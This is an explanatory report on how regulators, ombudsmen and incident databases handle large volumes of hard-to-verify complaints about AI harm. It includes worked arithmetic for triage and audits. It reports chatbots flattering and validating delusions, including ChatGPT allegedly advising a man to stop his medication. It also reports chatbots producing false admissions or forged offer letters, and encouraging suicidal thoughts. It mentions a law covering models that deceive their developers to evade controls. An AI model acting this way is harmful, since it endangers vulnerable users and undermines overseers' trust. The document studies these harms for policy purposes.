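# Handling complaints about AI harm when reports are many and hard to verify

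## What counts as a complaint about AI harm, and why so many are hard to check

People who believe an AI system has harmed them complain to the company that runs it, to regulators, to ombudsmen (officials who investigate grievances and try to settle them out of court) and to other dispute bodies. The harms they describe range from a wrong charge on a chatbot subscription to a psychotic episode. These bodies have limited staff and often cannot see what the AI system did, so they struggle to tell a true account from a mistaken or invented one. AI tools have also made it easy to write a long, formal complaint about anything. A complaint body therefore has to choose which complaints to investigate and decide what it owes the people whose complaints it does not investigate.

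### One mother's complaint

In March 2025 a woman in Utah contacted the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, about her son, who was having a delusional breakdown. She reported that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She wanted help stopping it, and had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. The FTC later released her account, with identifying details removed, in response to a public records request, and Gizmodo published it in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*.

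A complaint is a statement, by or for a person, that something harmed them, together with a request for an answer or a remedy. The mother's message meets this definition. A report is broader and includes any account of harm sent to a body that may use it, whether or not the sender wants anything back. The recipient may handle a complaint purely as a report, which seems to be what happened to the mother's message. According to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, the FTC does not respond to each complaint, but uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to inform the public about trends in fraud.

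Redress is whatever remedies the harm done to a person, which may be a correction, a removal, an apology, an explanation or money. Money would not have resolved the Utah mother's complaint, since she had paid nothing and wanted the advice to stop.

A complaint is valid if its central claim is true and falls within the body's remit. It is verifiable if the body can obtain the evidence to check that claim. Many complaints have only one of these properties. The mother made two claims: that ChatGPT gave the advice, and that it was making her son's delusions worse. A full record of the conversations would settle the first claim but only partly settle the second. Verifiability also depends on who is checking. A regulator with the power to demand OpenAI's records could check what ChatGPT wrote, but a journalist with only a redacted form could not.

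### Why the facts are out of reach

The mother was reporting her son's conversations with a machine at second hand, though she may have seen some of them because he had used her computer. Evidence also disappears. Another person who wrote to the FTC described an exchange with ChatGPT, after a son's funeral, that was so upsetting that the writer immediately deleted the app and every conversation and kept only screenshots.

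Some complainants question the chatbot and submit its answers as admissions. In one complaint that FedScoop published, a user wrote that three versions of ChatGPT had "independently confirmed" that OpenAI stole the user's ideas. Such answers prove very little. A language model produces a plausible continuation of the conversation, so a user who presses for an admission may well get one, even though the model has no access to the company's files.

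An investigator might instead try to repeat the conversation. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a sensible warning one time and dangerous advice the next. Turning the randomness down does not fully solve this. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected data using two of Google's Gemini models with the "temperature", which governs the randomness, set to zero. They still warned that a second run might give a different dataset, because neither the models nor the attached web search was guaranteed to behave the same way. A chatbot that answers a single question about medication safely may also answer it badly after months of talk about hostile parents. Good advice in the investigator's test is therefore weak evidence against the mother's account.

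Complaints are also hard to check because companies change the product. In April 2025, a month after the Utah complaint, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, excessively sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). It also introduced memory across separate chats that month. By August, people were complaining to the FTC that OpenAI had taken GPT-4o away. Anyone who opened the mother's case that autumn would have tested a different system, unless OpenAI had kept the old one and was willing to run it.

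It can also be hard to tell whether AI caused the harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence here on psychological harm. It analysed accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. Of 237 responses, 185 were kept, 95 from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians working in pairs judged that delusions were present in 102 of the accounts, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those.

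In 32.4% of the accounts, the person already had a psychiatric diagnosis. The true share is probably higher, because the form for second-hand accounts had no question about diagnoses. The figure was 54.7% among people writing about themselves and 8.9% in second-hand accounts. So in many cases an illness, a chatbot and other things in the person's life were all involved. The clinicians also found it hard to agree on what had happened to the person, even leaving aside the cause. The two raters gave the same answer on whether delusions were present for about 71% of accounts, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Morrin and colleagues treat the accounts as an early warning signal and decline to infer how common such harm is or whether chatbots cause it. That seems right for unverified stories from people who came forward because they wanted to report harm.

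The number of users makes coincidence hard to rule out. As *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) recounts, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Some of them would have fallen ill without using a chatbot. For others, a chatbot may have triggered the illness, and a letter from a frightened parent would probably read much the same in either case. By comparison, Gizmodo found that the FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT, on all subjects, in about a year. Complaint counts are a poor guide to how much harm there is because they can overstate or understate it.

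Unfair treatment is also hard to check because it may not be visible in any single case. Suppose a bank's software turns down applicants from one district more often than equally creditworthy applicants from elsewhere. Each rejected applicant gets a letter giving a believable reason. The pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions, and an individual applicant may not know that software made the choice. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, reported "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI, while citing a survey in which around three-quarters of UK firms were deploying it. The software may be working well, but it is just as possible that customers cannot tell when AI played a part in a decision. The ombudsman asked for rules that would make firms explain how AI contributed.

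### Complaints about AI and complaints written with AI

Few of the cases that reach the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service are about AI, but many people use AI to argue them. From a small early sample, the ombudsman estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of the responses it receives to its initial assessments. AI improved some of these responses, and the ombudsman expects it to help people who find writing hard or face a language barrier. Other responses cited laws and past decisions that do not exist. Professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of any award, have sometimes sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

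A complaint can be about AI, written with AI, both or neither. The Utah complaint is about AI, and its wording ("The consumer is reporting on behalf of her son") suggests that a call-taker typed it. A ChatGPT-drafted letter about an overdraft fee is written with AI but not about it. Some of the FTC filings are probably both. One protests against the removal of GPT-4o and supports its argument with a link containing a ChatGPT tracking tag.

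The distinction between complaints about AI and complaints written with AI matters because most of what researchers know about overloaded complaint systems concerns submissions written with AI about other things, such as benefits, taxes and bank charges. Several bodies still receive few complaints about AI. It is a fairly safe inference that channels for AI harm will face the same overload, since people with a grievance against a chatbot already have a tool that can help them write the complaint.

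### How large the flood is

Flooding is a rise in the number or complexity of submissions that strains the body receiving them. Schmitz and colleagues call a rise in number "quantitative" flooding and a rise in complexity "qualitative" flooding. Limiting how many letters one person may send helps with the first but doesn't prevent a single letter from being far too long. They use the term "agentic flooding" when AI causes the surge, whether through ordinary chatbots or more autonomous systems.

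A language model with web search listed 2,288 government services that might be affected, across 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from health to tax to regulatory complaints. A service entered the final dataset if AI could plausibly make submissions easier, there was evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. A human reviewer checked every case before it was included.

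Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions passed screening. Government officials blamed AI in 58, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Submissions increased in 50 cases (60%) and became more complex in 76 (90%), with both happening in 42. In 87% of cases, AI just made text easier to produce, and a person then submitted it by hand. Some filings in the German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, ran past 4,000 pages. Most of the people involved acted in good faith. The exceptions included Brazilians who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and a few organised campaigns, for example to challenge entries on US voter rolls. The strain so far has been moderate, and in 21 cases public bodies adopted AI tools of their own to cope.

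Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes that AI caused the surges. They searched only for positive cases, yearly volume figures exist for just 25 of the 84, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The 84 out of 2,288 also can't be treated as a rate, because most candidates were excluded for lacking a public statement blaming AI, and an overloaded office may never make one. The researchers argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because officials in different countries read the same news, and chatbot prose is easier to notice than ordinary growth in demand.

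Figures from ombudsmen have the same weakness. The European Ombudsman (2026), who deals with complaints about the EU administration, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before. The office attributes the rise partly to AI tools that suggest it to people looking for help, which is different from AI drafting their letters. Inquiries rose much less, from 415 to 492. Chatbots might be sending people to the wrong office, or the office might have been unable to keep up. In Australia, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*, the national financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, and finds that irrelevant or inaccurate AI-written material can slow its work. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales recorded 4,507 complaints in 2025-26, up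 27% in a year and three times the level of twenty years ago. Roughly half of that twenty-year increase had already happened by 2022-23, when ChatGPT was new, so something besides AI was driving complaints up.

### Inside an AI-harm inbox

The FTC's files give the best public view of complaints about AI itself. FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Many describe ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that users could not cancel, "unlimited" plans with hidden limits, lost files and support staff who never replied. Some have nothing to do with the companies. One person lost thousands of dollars to a fake job site with "openai" in its address, and others confused xAI with crypto services.

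The 93 ChatGPT complaints that Gizmodo obtained are just as mixed. Some report physical harm, such as a dog that fell ill after its owner followed feeding advice and a user whose skin burned after following instructions for cleaning a washing machine. Others describe severe psychological harm. A person in Virginia reported staying awake for more than 24 hours in fear of assassination, after weeks of stories that ChatGPT had presented as real. Neither outlet could verify the complaints.

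Triage is the first sorting of complaints, which decides what gets investigated and in what order. Whoever does it has to find the Virginia and Utah complaints among the billing disputes, and a complaint's tone is not much help. One filing alleges that Google's chatbot signed a $2.5 million investment commitment and that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to pay the writer a salary. It is almost certainly invalid as a contract claim, but it could be a valid and serious complaint about chatbots making promises that a person believed. Another complainant described three months in which ChatGPT invented a hiring process, including two forged offer letters. Morrin and colleagues found loss of insight, meaning that a person no longer recognises their beliefs as a symptom, in 40.5% of the accounts they studied, so some of the people with the most serious injuries may write the least believable complaints.

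There are five competing views on how a complaint channel should handle many reports that are hard to verify, each drawn from an existing system. The first, from data protection, is that the body owes every complainant an answer. The second is that it should use reports as data about a product and promise the sender little or nothing, as product safety agencies do. The third, which large online platforms follow in moderating content, is that the company should decide first and certified outside bodies should hear disputes. The fourth, modeled on financial complaints, is that complaining should be harder or more expensive so that fewer weak cases arrive. The fifth, from product liability law, is that whoever holds the records should have to prove what happened.

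## Where a person harmed by an AI system can complain today

The Utah mother wrote to the FTC because she could not find a phone number for OpenAI. In late 2026, a parent living in the United States or the European Union has more places to complain, but few of them have to reply and hardly any can remedy the harm.

| Channel | Who may use it | What the recipient must do | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
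| AI company | Mainly its users | Depends on the company and country | Whatever the company chooses to offer |
| FTC | Anyone | Nothing for the individual | None |
| State attorney general | Usually consumers in the state | Depends on the state | Sometimes a reply or money |
| California's SB 53 channel | Developers and the public | Receive and review reports | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Take the complaint into account | None |
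| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions | Explain the decision | An explanation |
| Public incident databases | Anyone, for those open to submissions | Nothing by law | None |

### Starting with the company

ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini let users mark a bad answer with a thumbs-down and add a comment. This works for someone who has just read the answer and knows it is wrong. The mother was not the user, so she would have had to send the feedback from her son's account. A rating also doesn't open a case that someone at the company has to close. To open one, a user has to contact the support desk, which does not always reply, as some of the FTC complaints show.

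A poor complaint channel at the company matters because the company is in the best position to help. It holds the conversations and can change the chatbot without waiting for anyone's investigation. It also relies on people outside to report what its software has missed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, and it would probably be even harder to detect automatically that a user has stopped taking his medication.

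Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help members of the public report harm, for instance when they lack the technical knowledge to describe it. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to give users a way to report problems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). EU law lets users of online platforms appeal moderation decisions, but this does not cover complaints about what a chatbot says, such as its advice about medication.

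### Federal and state authorities in the United States

The FTC received 6.47 million reports in 2024. The agency does not answer them and, according to *Complaints.gov* by its former chief technologist, Meyer (2025), does not ask companies to respond either. Its website does not make this clear to the people filling in the form. The FTC runs a shared database, Consumer Sentinel, with 1,373 member agencies, so an investigator elsewhere might still come across a complaint, but the person who filed it would have no way of knowing.

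A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, is a better place to complain. These offices can sue companies under state consumer law, and many also forward a complaint to the company and ask it to reply. They act for the state, but do not become the complainant's lawyer, and any money from a lawsuit may come years later. Complaints can also reveal a pattern before anyone has proved a single case. Meyer, who worked on the Ohio attorney general's complaint system, recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis there was a stream of letters about companies that "lost" mortgage documents.

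If the mother had been complaining about her bank's chatbot, she could have gone to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB sends each complaint to the financial company, which has about two weeks to confirm that the person is a customer, look into the problem and report back. In 2024 companies returned at least $93.5 million to complainants. That is about $34 for each of the 2.7 million complaints the bureau processed, which suggests that most people got an answer but no money. Still, someone stuck in a loop with a bank's chatbot could expect a reply from the company, unlike someone whose son's chatbot was feeding his delusions. The difference depends on which industry Congress gave a complaint system, not on how serious the harm is. Even the CFPB's system may not last, because its acting director, Russell Vought, said in October 2025 that he planned to close the bureau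 within months.

California has a channel specifically for AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and from the public. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the term covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and death or injury results;
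- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

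The mother's complaint almost certainly falls outside all four. One man's delusions are not a catastrophe under the law, and ChatGPT gave its advice in ordinary use. Members of the public will rarely see the events that do qualify, since a theft of weights or a model deceiving its developer would be discovered inside the company. The public channel is likely to be more useful to researchers and former employees than to injured users. The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how many people have used the channel. New York's similar law, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition.

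### Complaining under the EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on the market. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and follow its own procedures, but Article 85 does not require it to decide the individual complaint or compensate anyone. EU data protection law gives complainants a stronger right to an answer, but only about the use of their personal data.

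A complaint about ChatGPT would go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the office is solely responsible for most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities.

The European Commission's AI Office has an online complaint tool. Complainants must give their name and contact details, say in which country the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. The Commission promises them a reference number, confidential treatment and a message if the complaint is outside the office's remit, but it does not promise to tell them the result. The office may pass a complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents.

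The form asks about a broken rule, which is harder for a parent to identify than a harm. Her best argument would probably rest on the Act's ban on manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Sycophantic advice to a delusional man might qualify, but she would be arguing about the design of a system she cannot inspect. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which seems closer to her concern, but the complaint tool excludes that duty. Only a "downstream provider", a company that builds its own product on someone else's model, can complain about it, through a separate email channel. The office's third route is anonymous but open only to whistleblowers with a professional connection to the companies.

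Much of the AI Act that an ordinary complainant might want to invoke is not yet in force. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it to postpone several parts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the revised timeline. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Most transparency duties began in August 2026. A new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services, will not apply until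 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

These dates strongly affect who has a usable complaint. A woman who finds that an app has made a fake nude image of her can now cite a specific ban and submit the image as evidence. A man who suspects that a bank's credit model is biased can also complain, but the high-risk duties that the bank or its supplier might have broken don't exist yet. He may also struggle to find the right office. When the Future of Privacy Forum checked in summer 2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their national contact points, and three more countries were awaiting final decisions.

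Article 86 would give the loan applicant a right to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The organisation that made the decision, not the software supplier, owes the explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies even when a human took part in the decision, while the related data protection rule covers only decisions made solely by machine. Article 86 would not help the Utah mother, since nobody used ChatGPT to decide anything about her son.

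It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. Article 113 of the Act does not postpone it, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them start only in December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until then. An applicant refused credit could reply that an annex to the Act already lists credit scoring. Until a court or the Commission settles this, the applicant can ask for an explanation but can't count on getting one.

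### Putting the harm on the public record

A person who gets no help from the authorities can still try to make the harm public. Two independent collections of incidents, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, accept submissions from anyone, and editors review them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a third, which uses language models to identify incidents in the news.

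*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it must exist and survive. The record must reach someone willing to report it, the database must pick up that report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. The Utah complaint reached someone willing to report it only because Gizmodo made a records request. The person who deleted every ChatGPT conversation still had a record only because they kept screenshots.

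The filters favour sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers who can attract attention. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a US chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral with a credit model that marks down residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The chatbot's answer will probably end up in a database, while the credit model may run for years and disappear before anyone identifies the pattern.

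The AIID's incidents also come from few people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents as of May 2024. The most common sources were American and British news outlets, led by the Guardian. Mengesha and colleagues report that by 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors who described their methods said they submitted articles they happened to read. The AIID is therefore closer to a well-edited press archive than to a complaints office. A parent may submit a case directly, but would find it hard to arrange the news coverage that usually gets a case noticed.

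Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They based this on figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, and assumed that other chatbots and their users behaved similarly. In the OECD's collection, they found three individual cases for that year after removing duplicates and general articles. The estimate is rough, and a bad conversation is not the same as an injury, but the gap is still far too large for anyone to judge from the database how common the problem is.

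### What follows a recorded harm

Cases that reach a database have already had more publicity than most, so companies could be expected to respond to them more often. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository. They read 200 cases closely to develop a list of ten possible responses, then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, label the whole set.

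In 51% of incidents, those responsible made a public statement, which could be an apology, an excuse or a denial. Someone investigated in 34%. Only 15% led to what the researchers call a remedy, which includes fines paid to the state. Those harmed received compensation in 65 incidents, or 6%. In one, a Milan court awarded an entrepreneur €3,800 because Google's autocomplete had damaged his reputation. Companies withdrew the product or feature in 4% of incidents.

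Xiao and colleagues conclude that responses to AI harm are mostly symbolic. That fairly describes the outcome for the people harmed, but it is too harsh on the response as a whole. In an earlier reading of the same incidents, the researchers found 671 with some tangible result, including refunds, redesigns, changes of staff or policy, and investigations that had consequences. The percentages are also approximate, because the model matched human labels for the type of response 87% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for error in a category as small as compensation. The data would not include private settlements, but they also leave out harms that never made the news, whose victims had less leverage.

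*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 48 of 962 incidents in the AIID had an official response tagged. Among these, harmed organisations tended to get more substantial responses, such as a formal investigation, while individual users might get a blog post. The finding is tentative because there are so few cases, but it fits with individual customers being much easier to ignore than companies.

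### A proposed clearinghouse

Meyer counts at least 176 US federal and state agencies that take consumer complaints, each with its own form. Only the CFPB publishes individual complaints in a database and gives companies a systematic way to reply. Meyer proposes a national clearinghouse, Complaints.gov, which the government could build in phases. It would begin as a simple website that directs people to the right agency. Agencies could then connect their existing systems to it, and eventually people could file a complaint there, follow its progress and read the company's answer. The public could search complaints with personal details removed, and read the original accounts of complainants who had agreed to publish them.

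The main objection to the proposal is that the CFPB system on which Meyer models it publishes unverified complaints. Financial companies have long complained that the bureau does not verify what people tell it, as National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, has argued that publishing unverified accounts falls short of the federal government's own standards for information quality. This is a serious problem for AI complaints, where the facts are often harder to establish than in a dispute over a bank charge. A searchable public file would have included the claim that Google's chatbot signed a $2.5 million investment commitment. The objection does not apply to the first phase, because directing a parent to the right agency requires no judgement about whether her story is true.

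Wei and Heim's study of incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation and nuclear power, points to a second difficulty. They found that one system rarely works both for learning from failures and for holding companies responsible for them, because people and companies are less open when a report may lead to a fine. The final phase of Complaints.gov, which they did not write about, would combine both purposes with customer service. Companies might answer individual complaints promptly but still say very little about what went wrong.

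The CFPB's procedure would also have to change to handle harms like the one in Utah. The company first confirms that the complainant is a customer. The mother was not a customer, and OpenAI could reasonably refuse to talk to her about her adult son's conversations. Nearly half of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed were also second-hand. A clearinghouse for AI complaints would need a way to accept such accounts and to cope with a large number of complaints. The CFPB received more than 5.2 million complaints in 2025 by early December, nearly twice its total for all of 2024.

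## The arithmetic of choosing which reports to investigate

A clearinghouse that accepted complaints like the Utah mother's would soon have more than its staff could investigate. They would have to judge from a quick first look which reports deserved more time. How well this works depends partly on their skill and partly on how many of the reports are true, which they can't control.

### Why most flagged reports can be false

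Triage works like a medical screening test. It flags some reports for investigation and dismisses the rest. Its detection rate is the share of true reports it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of false reports it flags. The base rate is the share of incoming reports that are valid. For simplicity, we assume that every report falls within the body's remit, so "valid" just means "true".

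Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the share of flagged reports that are true:

$$\text{share of flagged reports that are true} = \frac{b \times d}{b \times d + (1-b) \times f}$$

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The top line counts the true reports that the check flags, and the bottom line counts everything it flags.

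Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports about chatbots, of which 200 are true. Its first check flags 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, which is 160 true reports and 980 false ones. Only 14% of the 1,140 flagged reports are therefore true, and the check dismisses 40 true reports. It is still useful, because a flagged report is seven times as likely to be true as an average one.

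Now suppose another 40,000 reports arrive, all false. The same check now flags 5,140 reports, of which 3% are true. If the staff can still investigate only 1,140 and pick them at random from the flagged reports, they will find about 35 true cases instead of 160.

Assuming that all the extra reports are false may be too pessimistic. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws in February 2026 because so many of the reports were junk. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but the share that were real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, at least as high as before the AI surge. If the agency's extra 40,000 reports were true as often as its first 10,000, 1,000 of the 50,000 would be true.

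| | 10,000 reports | 40,000 false reports added | 40,000 of the same quality added |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged reports | 1,140 | 5,140 | 5,700 |
| Share of flagged that are true | 14% | 3% | 14% |
| True cases found in 1,140 investigations | 160 | about 35 | 160 |
| True cases missed | 40 | about 165 | 840 |

The flood of better reports leaves far more harmed people without help. It is also harder to notice, because investigators find as many true cases as before.

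When true reports are rare, reducing false alarms helps investigators more than catching the last few true reports. With the original 10,000 reports, a perfect detection rate would raise the share of flagged reports that are true from 14% to only 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives a similar example for software that detects AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic and the detector catches 90% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 48% of the flagged images will be synthetic.

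Real checks often do worse than this. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that look for bad references in scientific papers. At a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 references that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. Some other models caught at least 89% of the bad references but flagged so many good ones that less than 3% of their flags would be correct. Changing the base rate does not change which tool is best, but it can make even the best one useless. Anyone selling a triage tool should therefore have to state its false-alarm rate and the base rate they expect. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that major studies of tools for predicting violence before trial rarely report what share of "high-risk" flags are correct at the cut-off courts use.

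Computer security staff have the same problem with far lower base rates. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Another 49% correctly detected the activity they were meant to, but there was a good business reason for it. Some complaints about AI will also accurately describe something that broke no rule.

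### When a report is worth investigating

A 3% chance of being true may sound like a good reason to close a case. Whether it is depends on what the investigation could achieve and what it would cost. A report is worth investigating if

$$p \times H > C$$

where *p* is the chance that the report is true, *H* is the harm that an investigation would avoid or put right if it is, and *C* is the cost of looking. This follows from comparing the two choices. Dismissing the report costs nothing now but leaves an expected harm of *p* × *H* in place, while investigating costs *C* whether or not the report is true. Dividing both sides by *H* gives the lowest probability at which looking is worthwhile, *C*/*H*.

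Suppose a full investigation costs $2,000. A user disputes a $200 subscription charge, and the user's account is 90% likely to be true. The expected benefit of investigating is $180, so a full investigation would waste money. A parent reports that a chatbot is telling a delusional man to stop his medication. Staff think the report is only 3% likely to be true, but if it is, stopping the advice would prevent harm they value at $200,000. The expected benefit is $6,000, and the investigation would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Staff should put the less credible report first because the possible harm is so much greater.

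*H* includes only harm that the body can do something about. If the body can't obtain the conversations or make the company change anything, it has little reason to investigate even a severe harm. *H* also includes harm to people other than the complainant. The $200 charge becomes a strong case if the same billing fault affected 10,000 subscribers, because the total harm is then $2 million.

When more reports pass the test than the staff can handle, they should start with those that offer the most expected benefit for each hour of work. This raises the threshold in practice, because time spent on one case is not available for others. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about government departments and the National Health Service (NHS) in England, does something similar. It said in *Changes to the way we handle complaints about the NHS* (2024) that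 it would look further only into the more serious cases. *How we prioritise cases to have the most impact* lists severity first among the office's considerations, which also include whether the problem may affect many people. The list does not include how believable the account is, although the office says that it decides whether to investigate further based on the evidence. Senior staff review the criteria every six months and can change them to control the number of cases. The changes also apply to complaints already waiting, so a case that qualified when it joined the queue may later stop qualifying.

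The ombudsman also considers recent media attention, which is a poor guide to *H* for the same reason that news-based incident databases miss so many harms. Severity has a weakness too, because staff at first have to rely on the complainant's account of it, and people may learn to exaggerate.

Staff can partly solve this problem by starting with a check that is cheaper than a full investigation. A $20 phone call to the parent, asking for screenshots, is worth making even if the report has only a tiny chance of being true. If the agency gave its 1,140 flagged reports a second check with the same error rates as the first, it would keep 128 of the 160 true reports and only 98 of the 980 false ones, so 57% of the remaining reports would be true. It would also wrongly dismiss another 32 true reports, so the gravest reports should perhaps skip the second check. The calculation also assumes that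 the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both depend on how coherent the letter is, they will reject the same confused people, and the second will add very little. Asking for a record of the conversation is better because it brings in new evidence.

### Auditing the dismissed reports

An agency learns whether the reports it investigates are true, but not how many true reports it dismissed at triage. It could therefore believe its triage was working well while dismissing hundreds of valid complaints. To estimate how many it dismisses, it has to investigate a random sample of dismissed reports as thoroughly as the flagged ones.

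An audit that finds no true reports among those dismissed can still leave many undetected. Suppose auditors investigate 300 of the 8,860 reports that the invented agency dismissed before the flood, and none is true. If 1% of the dismissed reports were true, the chance of drawing 300 false ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the audit can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean about 89 missed cases. When an audit finds no true reports, dividing three by the sample size gives approximately this upper limit. In the example, 40 of the dismissed reports were true, and an audit of 300 would miss all of them about a quarter of the time. To rule out ten or more missed cases, the auditors would need to investigate roughly 2,300 dismissed reports without finding a true one, which is twice as many investigations as the agency can do.

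Even the smaller audit takes 300 investigations. If the agency had investigated 300 flagged reports instead, it would have found about 42 true cases, slightly more than the total number of true cases the first check dismissed. An audit is therefore worth doing only if the agency uses the results to improve its triage of later complaints. A small audit every month, with extra checks on dismissed reports of severe harm, would probably be better than one large audit. The auditors also need evidence that the first check lacked. If they have only the complainant's letter, they may find no true cases simply because they can't prove any.

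### What the measured rates measure

Complaint bodies rarely know their base rate. They usually publish an upheld rate, the share of decided complaints that end in the complainant's favour. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 30% of complaints in 2025/26, down from 34% the year before, according to *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. It counts a complaint as upheld when it closes the case with a better outcome for the complainant.

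The base rate can change even when people are just as honest as before. In April to June 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 26% of cases, or 30% excluding a batch of complaints about motor finance commission, none of which had succeeded. The rate also depends on who sends the complaints. In 2024/25 the service upheld about 37% of cases that consumers brought themselves and 27% of those from professional representatives. *Charging professional representatives* reports that after the service began charging representatives, the rate for their cases rose from 25% to 37%, excluding motor finance. The base rate therefore depends partly on how a body designs its complaint channel.

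The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman decided 22,006 complaints in 2025–26, investigated 4,335 and upheld 3,707, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services*. It upheld 86% of the complaints it investigated but only 17% of those it decided. Neither figure measures the share of complaints that were true. The office explains in *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services* that it first assesses whether a complaint needs a full investigation, and that in a growing number of cases it finds the council has already dealt with the matter properly. Some of those complainants were presumably right about the original fault. The office also warns on its *Cornwall Council* statistics page that a change to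 its investigation process in 2022–23 helped raise the average upheld rate.

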